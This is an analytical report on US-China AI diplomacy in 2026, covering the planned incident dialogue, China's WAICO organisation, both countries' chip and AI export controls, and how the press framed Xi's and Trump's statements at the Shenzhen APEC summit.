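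Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* examines earlier mechanisms, such as a US-China agreement on military safety at sea, and finds that dialogues last when officials meet regularly, keep the scope narrow, and see some practical value in taking part. Both sides have an obvious interest in hearing about a dangerous AI system early, and the scope could be narrow if they define "incident" carefully. The arrangement's weak point so far is regular meetings, since the only deadline the governments set was November and they have not shown that they met it.

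### How AI became "super intelligence"

The claim that both countries had adopted a new name for AI comes from the American side. Trump had used "super intelligence" at the UN on 22 September and in his post two days later. In its fact sheet on the summit, published at 11:29 p.m. Washington time on Friday 25 September, the White House announced that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence" or "SI". The menu on the fact sheet's web page still listed "Lead the World in AI" as a priority.

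On 29 September Trump signed an order requiring the federal government to use the new name and stop recognising the old one, 央视网 reports. He objected to the word "artificial" because it suggested that the technology was fake, "like the media". At a White House lunch the same day, he and the heads of six American technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a joint commitment on responsible development of the most advanced AI. He did so within a week of writing that he wanted to leave AI where it was, although he had chosen the setting and the only other parties were American companies.

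Chinese officials kept the term "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's announcement, published on the afternoon of the 26th in Beijing, uses it and does not mention an agreement to rename the technology. China's foreign ministry calls the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". CCTV.com (央视网) put the American term in quotation marks and explained that Trump had ordered his own government to use it.

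Chinese officials had changed their wording slightly by November. In the September readout they attributed the term "AI" to Trump, but in the Shenzhen readout they used his own term when reporting his remarks. Xi probably agreed to the Americans using their own word, or at least did not object, and the White House presented this as a joint decision.

The difference could cause trouble in a more detailed agreement. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people, so a lawyer could argue that a channel for "SI incidents" does not cover an ordinary chatbot. The Trump administration uses the word for all AI, so it is unlikely to argue this now, but negotiators would need to define the term, particularly if they wanted the text to outlast Trump's presidency.

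### September and November side by side

The table compares what Xi said about AI in Washington with the single sentence about AI in the Shenzhen readout. The wording comes from official or press translations.

| | Washington, 24 September | Shenzhen, 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | "AI must be kept under human control"; in public, "always under human control" | "ensure that AI is always under human control" |
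| Danger | "misuse and abuse of AI" | "security risks of AI" |
| Joint work | The two sides "can continue their dialogue" and "exchange views" | The two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" |
| Benefits | A people-centred approach; AI for human progress | Not in the sentence |
| Competition | The countries may compete but can cooperate more | Not in the sentence |

In Shenzhen, Xi repeated the demand for human control almost word for word, including "always", which he had used in public in Washington. The Shenzhen readout left out the benefits of AI and the remark about competition, perhaps only because it gave the subject one sentence. Xi also stopped mentioning the dialogue by name, which is odd because its next round was due that month.

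Two of the changes made the request a little stronger. "Security risks" is broader than "misuse and abuse", which covers things people do with AI, such as fraud or hacking. The Chinese term for "security risks" also covers accidents, although Xi had already pointed to that danger in September when he called for human control. "Coordination" also requires more of a government than an exchange of views. The change from "can" to "should" also suggests a stronger request, but a translated verb is weak evidence.

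Xi had made the point about human control in front of the cameras in Washington, but in Shenzhen in November he seems to have raised it only in private with Trump.

Trump's position changed more than Xi's. In September he wanted to leave AI as it was, but after Shenzhen he talked about minimum guardrails and common safety rules. If he meant it, this was the main advance of the November meeting, because his resistance had been the larger obstacle. But Beijing has not confirmed any such rules, and Trump had changed his mind about guardrails before.

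The Shenzhen meeting did not visibly advance the channel. The governments published no definition of an incident, no contact office and no date for further talks. They were more specific about trade. CBS News reported that their new Board of Trade began work in the week of the September summit. On 10 November, Bessent cited a Chinese promise to import at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans over two years, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Trade commitments are easier to specify because officials already have customs codes and prices for soybeans, while the two countries have no shared list of the ways an AI system can go wrong.

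## China's proposals for global AI rules

Xi asked the United States for coordination, but he has asked the rest of the world for common rules, common technical standards and a new international organisation. He set out these proposals most fully on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, a yearly trade fair and diplomatic meeting. The 2026 event drew more than 400,000 visitors and representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

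### The Shanghai speech

In the official English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), Xi makes four main points, on open innovation, safety, respect for different cultures, and international cooperation. On cooperation, he asks for "alignment and coordination on AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards". He wants countries to agree on a global framework "at an early date" and gives the UN an important role.

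Governance rules set out what companies or governments may do, while technical standards describe how a product should work so that products from different makers fit together. A standard might, for example, specify how an AI agent proves who sent it when it contacts a computer in another country. Standards usually start out voluntary, but governments often write them into purchasing rules. They are safety tools, but they also give a commercial advantage to a company whose own method becomes the standard, because it does not have to redesign its products to comply.

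China is particularly interested in standards for agents. At the conference, it launched an initiative to help agents from different makers trust and work with one another, according to *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* in India's World. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the conference, Samm Sacks describes sessions on whether agents should bear legal liability and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers.

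Xi did not draft any rules himself. He came closest in his remarks on safety, where he named some ways to keep AI under human control, a demand he later made to Trump.

| | To the world, Shanghai, 17 July | To Trump, Shenzhen, 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | All countries, with an important role for the UN | China and the United States |
| How | "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" | "communication and coordination" |
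| Human control | "ensure that AI is always under human control" | "ensure that AI is always under human control" |
| Shared rules | "governance rules and technical standards" | None mentioned |
| Help for poorer countries | 5,000 training places over five years, and regional centres | None mentioned |

The two English texts use identical wording on human control, so the Shanghai speech is probably the best public guide to what Xi meant in Shenzhen. It suggests that he wanted governments to watch for dangerous behaviour and prepare for emergencies, as well as declare a principle.

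Near the end of the speech, Xi also called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to DigiChina, knows of no earlier case of him using that phrase about AI specifically. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", but Arcesati points out that the word can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. She is not sure that China's leaders share many safety researchers' worry about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

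Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reads the phrase more cynically, arguing that human control in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet. The Party certainly wants to control what AI tells Chinese citizens. But the Party would also lose control of a system that nobody could stop, and Xi's references to "loss of control" and emergency response suggest that censorship is not his only concern.

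Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, says Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks on AI, but in Shanghai Xi made it his second point of four. Lu plausibly attributes the change to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged, officials could treat the dangers of the most capable systems as a distant problem. Now that they are close to the best, China has more to worry about at home, and it can also gain more abroad by looking responsible.

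In the same part of the speech, Xi objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He did not name a country, but he almost certainly meant the United States, which cites national security when it limits the sale of advanced chips to China.

### From principles to an organisation

Much of this was already in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in October 2023 at a Beijing forum for countries in China's Belt and Road investment programme. It called for developers to keep AI under human control, for systems to be tested according to their risk, and for developing countries to have a larger say.

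Tao (2025), in *South-South cooperation*, describes the initiative as a set of principles that China turned into concrete steps with an action plan in July 2025. The steps are somewhat less concrete than that suggests, because the plan has no deadlines or penalties. Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government, presented it in Shanghai together with the proposal for a world AI organisation (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens by calling AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". Most of the plan's thirteen points concern innovation, infrastructure, data and help for developing countries. The one on safety asks countries to test for risks, share information about threats and prepare emergency responses. The US-China AI channel could do part of this between those two countries.

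According to Fudan University in Shanghai, Li's proposal for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) named the city as its likely headquarters. Xi took up the idea at the APEC summit in Gyeongju on 1 November 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026.

China has changed its position since 2023, when it supported talks within the UN on an institution to govern AI. WAICO is separate from the UN. This makes it much quicker to set up, because China does not have to persuade all the UN's other members and the United States cannot vote against it. However, WAICO cannot claim to represent the world. Chinese officials have tried to offset this disadvantage by stressing their support for the UN, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

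### The organisation in late 2026

WAICO is an "independent intergovernmental international organization" headquartered in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). That means governments join it by treaty, and companies cannot be members.

Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026) reports that the first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That made 37, but by November Chinese officials were counting 38 founding members. The additional member could be a later signatory, or China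 itself if the ministry had left it out of the original 29.

No Western country was among the first signatories. India was the only founding member of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, to stay out. India's World attributes this to distrust of Chinese influence over critical technologies and to the state of relations between India and China.

Xi said in July that WAICO had "come into being", but it was still largely a plan when he hosted APEC. China's legislature approved the agreement only on 6 November, in a decision published by Xinhua. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and would work to get the organisation running, Xinhua reported. Treaties of this kind usually need several ratifications to take effect, so this one was probably not yet in force during the summit. Neither the decision nor Guo's statement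 gives the number required.

WAICO will have a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. China's influence will depend heavily on the Council's voting rules, which do not seem to be public. If each country had one vote, the other members could outvote China. If decisions required consensus, China could block any of them. If votes were weighted by financial contributions, China could probably control the organization.

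No budget seems to be public either. Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), wrote in August that little was known about WAICO's funding or how it would work. Xi promised 5,000 training places, centres for applying AI in several regions, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, but these are China's pledges, and it could deliver them without WAICO.

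The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) appears to put access to AI ahead of safety. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists three objectives: wider cooperation, more access to AI, and "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI. Its main listed functions are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. None of these requires anyone to test a dangerous model or investigate an accident. In November, Guo likewise said that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and training for developing countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

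Many members probably want it that way. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told a panel at the Shanghai conference that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first had to be able to use the technology. Governments with few computers and engineers have more immediate problems than an AI system escaping control.

WAICO could still improve safety. Blablová cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. If members that rely on those models demanded better testing, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to provide it.

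### The omission in Shenzhen

Xi did not mention WAICO in his published remarks to the APEC leaders in Shenzhen, although China's foreign ministry had invited more countries to join it ten days earlier. Neither Chinese officials nor outside experts seem to have explained the omission.

Xi may have had two reasons for not promoting the organisation in Shenzhen. At least six of APEC's 21 members (China, Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Brunei and Vietnam) had signed the agreement, but the United States and its closest allies had not, so promoting it would have divided a meeting that China wanted to end in consensus. Trump's presence in Shenzhen may also have mattered. When Xi promoted the organisation in South Korea in 2025, Trump had already left.

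### What China requires of its own developers

China's domestic AI rules are binding and sometimes very detailed, unlike its global proposals, which are voluntary and general. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. A national standards committee issued guidance in 2024 on how to test such services. Under the guidance, staff draw at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable.

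Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Some labels must be visible to users, and others are stored in the file's metadata for software to read.

These duties are stricter than anything the APEC leaders have endorsed, but they mostly concern the content that models produce for the Chinese public. The 2024 guidance lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. A model could pass the 1,000-question test without anyone checking whether its operators could stop it if it went wrong. Lu wrote in July that China still focuses on the safety of applications and "imposes modest requirements on foundation models", the general-purpose systems on which applications are built.

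Chinese experts have also considered the larger dangers of AI. A government-backed safety framework published in September 2025 discusses loss of control, but companies do not have to follow it. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government, rather than a regulator.

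The 2023 measures also exempt developers that do not offer a service to the public in China, so a model released only for download abroad can fall outside them. This gap matters for WAICO because downloadable models are the main thing China has to offer poorer countries. A hospital in Laos or Kenya that runs one may get little protection from Chinese law.

Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects the Shanghai speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. Those measures would make Xi's international proposals more credible. So far he has asked other governments to keep AI under human control, but his own government does not seem to have made this a specific legal duty for the developers of its strongest models.

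### Whether WAICO serves China or its members

The main concern about WAICO is that China built it to increase its own influence. *China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, published by the Indian defence institute IDSA, describes it as part of a "China-led AI governance architecture". Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, writing for CEIAS, thinks WAICO could increase China's influence without replacing any existing body. In his view, it would train officials, set standards and bring governments together until China's approach, which includes strong state control over information, seemed normal. Members could then argue for that approach at the UN.

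Blablová expects less influence on the rules themselves. Based on the evidence so far, she sees WAICO mostly as a framework for projects that China was already running with individual countries. It might still bring China more partners, reliable support at the UN and new users for Chinese models.

That last benefit could be the most durable. If a health ministry trains its engineers in China and builds its records system on a Chinese model, it will probably choose the technical standard that system already meets, without any pressure from Beijing. India's World argues that such dependence often lasts longer than a diplomatic agreement. Open-weight models reduce the dependence somewhat, because a country that has downloaded one can keep running it even if relations with China break down. But it would still need China for new versions, and Chatham House cites reports that Chinese agencies have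 discussed restricting foreign downloads.

Chinese sources reply that poorer countries have too little say elsewhere. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026; roughly, "Global AI governance depends on action"), a commentary from the state-run newspaper Economic Daily, calls them badly under-represented in decisions about AI. Tsinghua CISS (2026), a security studies centre at a leading Beijing university, presents WAICO as a way to strengthen poorer countries' voice.

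This is partly true. The G7, a group of rich democracies, invited the heads of leading AI companies to its 2026 summit in France, and no developing country is a member. But a few weeks later the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought together all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Poorer countries can therefore take part in talks elsewhere, but they lack power because the dialogue is non-binding and few of them have companies that build advanced models.

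It is unclear whether WAICO would give them more power. It has no authority over American developers, and its members' influence over Chinese ones depends on voting rules that outsiders have not seen. Schaefer thinks China's offer is more attractive than its earlier attempts at technology organisations, which mostly achieved little, but wants to see a wider range of countries join before calling it a success. A better test would be whether the members ever adopt a rule that restricts Chinese companies, such as requiring independent testing of a model before its release abroad.

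## Chip restrictions and export controls during the same weeks

While China was inviting other countries to build on its AI, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. A month later, on the day Trump left for Asia, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on the advanced chips that Chinese companies use to train models. The US rule took effect on 19 November, the day Xi met Trump.

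### The American rule

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them. A developer in Hangzhou could train a model over the internet on chips in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) why this was legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed that view in 2014.

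The Bureau of Industry and Security has now narrowed that exception. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to Chinese companies. A firm counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so the rule also covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. The same limits apply to companies from Macau and from other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran.

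"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s. Developers train the strongest models on tens of thousands of chips, so the limit also covers much smaller projects. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, adds that the limit applies to linked data centres as a group. A customer could not easily avoid it by spreading one training job over several connected sites.

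The rule binds several kinds of company, and some have longer to comply than others.

| Who | What they must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| A company supplying chips to a data centre | Check who will use them, and get a licence if Chinese use will exceed the limit | From 19 November 2026 |
| A data centre that later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit | Get a licence for the change of use | From 19 November 2026 |
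| A data centre that was already serving them | Get a licence to continue, or "face future export restrictions" | Within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |
| A company shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Get a licence, whoever the data centre's customers are | From 19 November 2026 |

BIS chose those five countries because it sees a higher risk that chips sent there will be passed on to China. Shipments to American-owned companies there need no licence if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose some access to American technology.

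ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the rule took effect immediately on the 16th. Under the official text, however, it took effect on publication in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, on the 19th. It is an "interim final" rule, which applies while the public comments on it. BIS will accept comments until 19 January and could then change the details.

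The rule still allows some renting. Officials will judge each licence application on its merits, and systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. A Chinese shopping site could therefore rent many chips to decide what to show its customers, but the data centre would need a licence before the site could use the chips to train a chatbot.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants to stop Chinese companies from using American chips to train advanced models, which it says could support weapons development, cyberattacks and disinformation. A Chinese company can need a licence however thoroughly it tests its models.

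The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, rather than BIS itself. Bessent was therefore responsible for both the American work on the AI incident channel and a department that helped write the new restrictions.

Domestic politics probably explains the rule's timing. Bessent had publicly accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule appeared, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Wiley Rein calls the rule "long-awaited", so officials had probably been working on it before the scandal gave them a reason to hurry.

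### The H200, which China may still buy

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy with an American licence. Nvidia has released faster chips since the H200, but the United States does not allow it to sell them to China. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to sell the H200 to China. Officials now consider each application separately if the seller meets extra security requirements.

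The Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties by 11 May, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The chips were Nvidia H200s and a roughly comparable AMD chip. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon says all four companies have ties to the Chinese military. According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), the approvals began in December 2025.

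Nvidia says it made "limited shipments" under strict conditions and has now stopped sending H200s to China, even where it has a licence. Neither the company nor the government seems to have said how many of the chips arrived.

AsiaOne quotes Bessent as blaming the low sales on "a paucity of orders" from China. He says orders are few because Chinese companies are trying to build their own chips, though he thinks they are "probably many years behind". He gave no figures. Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell more than 3.4 million chips, almost four times what the department approved, so they evidently expected strong demand at the start of the year. But the applications don't show how many chips customers had ordered, and demand may have fallen since.

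If Chinese chips really are many years behind, it is a little surprising that Chinese companies would pass up the H200. The licence conditions may have put them off. They could also rent newer Nvidia chips abroad, which would have made buying an older one less attractive. If renting was the reason, the November rule might increase Chinese orders for the H200, unless Nvidia keeps its shipments suspended or Beijing discourages purchases.

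Bessent also told CNBC that remote access "has been curtailed". That was premature, because the rule had been in force for only one day and data centres with existing Chinese customers had almost three months to get a licence. He concluded that no further restrictions were needed. Many members of Congress disagree. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review chip licences and having the Commerce Department track where the chips go.

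### China's draft controls

China's proposal of 16 October covers AI technology leaving the country, whoever the buyer is. It lists 23 technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). A Chinese company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface (a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's).

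Under the draft, for example, a bank in Jakarta could use a restricted Chinese model without a licence by sending its questions to the developer's servers in China. The developer would have to apply for a licence to install the model on the bank's own computers. When the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer controls it and can cut the bank off, but a bank with its own copy might alter it or pass it on.

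Washington has just restricted remote use because a rented chip is nearly as useful to a Chinese developer as one it owns, while Beijing would leave it unrestricted because a customer who only sends questions to a model never receives the technology.

The United States and China also differ on controlling AI models. In its November rule, BIS formally scrapped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced and which included a control on exporting model weights. American export policy now concentrates on chips, where the United States is strongest, while China is proposing to control models.

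The draft exempts any technology that developers have already made public, in a release or a research paper, and would create a simpler licensing procedure for new open-source exports. Poorer countries that rely on downloadable Chinese models could therefore keep the versions they have, but Chinese officials would have a say over later ones.

The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. That aim is plausible, since a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once others have copied it. But the controls would also help China keep its best technology from competitors, and the ministry could use the same licence for either purpose.

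The proposal was still a draft when Xi met Trump, and China does not seem to have published a final list by early December. Even so, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final version takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

The Chinese controls would affect the United States much less than the American controls affect China, because American laboratories build their own models, while many Chinese developers want American chips. Some American start-ups, however, build products on Chinese open-weight models and could lose access to later versions if Chinese officials refused a licence.

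### Beijing's response

China objected to the chip rule on 17 November, two days before the presidents met. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He said the United States had overstretched the idea of national security. Xi had made the same complaint in Shanghai in July without naming a country.

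The commerce ministry went further in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), threatening unspecified countermeasures if Washington persists. Its spokesperson said the rule departs from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state" and asked the United States to return to settling differences through consultation.

Neither ministry mentioned the AI dialogue or the incident channel in these published remarks. China may have left them out to protect the talks, or to avoid spoiling a summit it was about to host.

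### Whether the rivalry leaves room for cooperation on safety

Bessent thinks the two can coexist. He told CNBC that keeping a human involved in major military operations has "nothing to do with competition", which implies that rivals can agree on it. He also said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead, which would be a reason to keep competing even after an agreement.

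The Cold War offers some support for the first. The United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from around 1950, and kept doing so while Washington and Moscow negotiated a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 and limits on missiles in 1972. In 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI despite chip controls that Beijing strongly opposed. In Shenzhen, Xi asked Trump to coordinate on AI three days after the new rule came out.

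Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, has made a stronger case for restrictions. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he argued that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the main race would be between a few Western laboratories, which could more easily agree to slow down. This argument for chip controls as a safety measure depends on China falling well behind and on American companies using the extra time to be more cautious. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit commercially from the restrictions.

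China's complaints about the rule suggest the opposite. Guo and the commerce ministry both said it went against understandings the two countries had reached. They did not say it would harm cooperation on AI safety, but a government that thinks its rival ignores past understandings has less reason to seek new ones. In *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article, Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo argue more broadly that the pursuit of dominance makes both countries less safe, and that the two should work together on the technology's risks instead.

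Even Trump seems to accept that restrictions strain diplomatic relations. ABC News reports that on the day the rule came out, he suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

Beijing has broken off safety talks over other disputes before. In July 2024, it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Four months later, Xi still agreed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Leaders can apparently agree on a brief statement when relations are poor, but regular meetings between officials are easier to cancel. The unfinished AI channel depends on such meetings, though no public evidence shows that the chip rule delayed the round planned for November.

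The importance of the rivalry also depends on what the two countries are trying to agree on. Sharing warnings about AI incidents, or requiring an officer to approve a strike, has little effect on who builds the best model. Bessent's position is convincing for agreements of this kind.

The argument is much less convincing for an agreement that limits how powerful models become, or how fast. If each government believes its best defence is to be ahead, neither will want to slow down. China would have a further reason to refuse, because a limit agreed while it is short of chips could keep it behind the United States. It might accept one if it cared more about slowing the United States than catching up, but the chip controls make it easy for Chinese officials to suspect that any American proposal for restraint is another attempt to keep China behind.

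Chip controls could also make such a limit easier or harder to check. Inspectors would need to know who is using a large amount of computing power, and data centres that must identify their Chinese customers will have records of this. But if the controls push China to make its own chips, as Bessent says is happening, more of its training will run on hardware that American suppliers and regulators cannot trace.

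## How commentators read the difference between Xi and Trump

Several reporters at the Shenzhen summit treated AI as part of the quarrel over chips. The idea that Xi and Trump had clashed over AI governance took hold on the evening of 19 November, when news sites began combining Trump's speech to the APEC leaders and Xi's later request for coordination in single headlines. The two presidents do disagree about global rules for AI, but their statements in Shenzhen are poor evidence of it because the two men were addressing different audiences on different subjects.

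### How two statements became one exchange

Euronews published an article by Jonathan Benton at 19:02 Shenzhen time under the headline "Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation". In headlines, "as" usually joins events that happen together, often ones that contrast, but Trump had spoken roughly three hours before he met Xi. The headline also leaves out whom Xi wanted to cooperate with, so readers would naturally assume he was asking for the global rules Trump had just refused.

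The article also appeared in at least eight other languages. The web address of the Portuguese version begins with words that mean "United States and China debate the future of AI", although there is no record of such a debate.

EconoTimes published Elias Mercer's *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) almost nine hours later. This headline is more accurate, since "U.S.-China" shows that Xi was addressing one country. The line beneath it is worded less carefully and places Xi's request "at an APEC meeting". Mercer's opening sentence describes the two presidents as "underscoring different approaches to AI governance".

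Further down, Mercer separates the two events and cites China's foreign ministry as the source for Xi's request. He adds that, according to the ministry, Trump also called for cooperation, and that the ministry's account describes no safety mechanism agreed by the leaders. The full article gives a much less dramatic picture than the headline.

Mercer had written about Trump's speech earlier that day, in EconoTimes' *Trump Opposes ‘Globalist Regulation’ of AI at APEC Summit in China* (2026). The entire text is one sentence about a headline from Anadolu, the Turkish state news agency. Mercer did point out that the headline did not name the rules Trump opposed. But his later article links to this one as previous coverage, so readers who followed the link for details of Trump's position would have found only a description of another outlet's headline.

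The Chinese summary of the Xi–Trump meeting came out at about 16:20, so reporters who wrote before then could not have compared the speech with Xi's request. They made other comparisons. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), a report from the French news agency AFP, discusses the race between the two countries and the dangers they share. iNews24's *트럼프 "AI 위험은 관리하되 성장 막는 규제는 반대"* ("Trump: manage AI's risks, but oppose rules that block growth", 2026), by the South Korean reporter Jeong Seung-pil, focuses on Trump.

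| Shenzhen time | Source | What the report sets beside Trump's speech |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, 11:42 | iNews24 | Nothing that Xi said about AI |
| 13:10 | Business Standard | New American chip restrictions |
| 13:24 | Castillo and Kurtenbach | Chip restrictions, and Asian leaders' wish for AI to be shared and regulated |
| 14:10 | Hürriyet Daily News | The race with China, and shared risks |
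| 14:20 | IANS | Xi's speech on AI and growth |
| about 16:20 | (China releases its summary) | |
| 19:02 | Euronews | Xi's request to Trump |
| 20 November, 03:45 | EconoTimes | Xi's request to Trump |

IANS made the fairest comparison of the day, because it set Trump's speech beside what Xi told the same people at the same meeting. The two presidents look rather alike there. Xi wanted APEC's members to use more AI and move data across borders more easily, Trump promised that nobody would stifle the technology, and neither asked the other leaders for safety rules.

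The Korean headline keeps both halves of Trump's remark, while the two paired headlines leave out his warning about AI's "bad elements", the part closest to Xi's position. However, Jeong's article omits the word "globalist", which makes Trump seem to oppose any rule that slows the industry, including an American one.

BigGo Finance announced in a headline at 00:55 on the 20th that the two leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails", almost three hours before Mercer's article on the same day's events presented them as divided. The headline went further than Trump's own words, but it shows how much the coverage depended on which remarks an editor chose. Trump looked like an opponent of AI safety in his speech and like Xi's partner in it when NBC interviewed him a few hours later.

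### Whether the two statements conflict

Two policy statements contradict each other if a government that carried out one would have to break the other. Xi's request and Trump's speech were both vague, so the easiest way to check whether they contradict each other is to consider specific steps that the two countries might agree on.

| Possible step | Would it answer Xi's request to Trump? | Does Trump's speech rule it out? |
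|---|---|---|
| The two governments warn each other about dangerous AI incidents | Yes | No |
| Both promise to keep a human involved in major military attacks | Yes | No |
| Both make their own developers prove that they can shut a model down | Yes | Unclear: the rule would not be global, but it would "control" SI |
| An international body writes safety rules for every country | It goes well beyond the request | Yes |

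The governments could exchange warnings or make the military promise without either president going back on his word. Trump had already agreed to exchange warnings in September, when he accepted the AI safety channel that CBS News reported. The shutdown rule might conflict with Trump's position, depending on whether he objects to all limits or only to those imposed by foreigners. He clearly rejected rules from an international body, but Xi did not ask for those in Shenzhen.

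The two Shenzhen statements differ less than the paired headlines implied. Mercer's article comes closer to this view than the other one does, since he reports that Xi wanted coordination between two countries and that Trump wanted cooperation too. He still concludes that their approaches differ. His reason is that Xi had made "a similar case for international cooperation" in Shanghai in July, when he called for shared governance rules and technical standards.

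Xi's Shanghai speech is the best evidence that the leaders disagree fundamentally. He wants common rules for AI and has founded an international organisation to promote them, while Trump's officials reject global AI governance altogether. The request in Shenzhen could reasonably be seen as a small part of the same campaign. But the word "similar" obscures a large difference, because Trump could agree to coordinate with China and still refuse everything Xi proposed in July.

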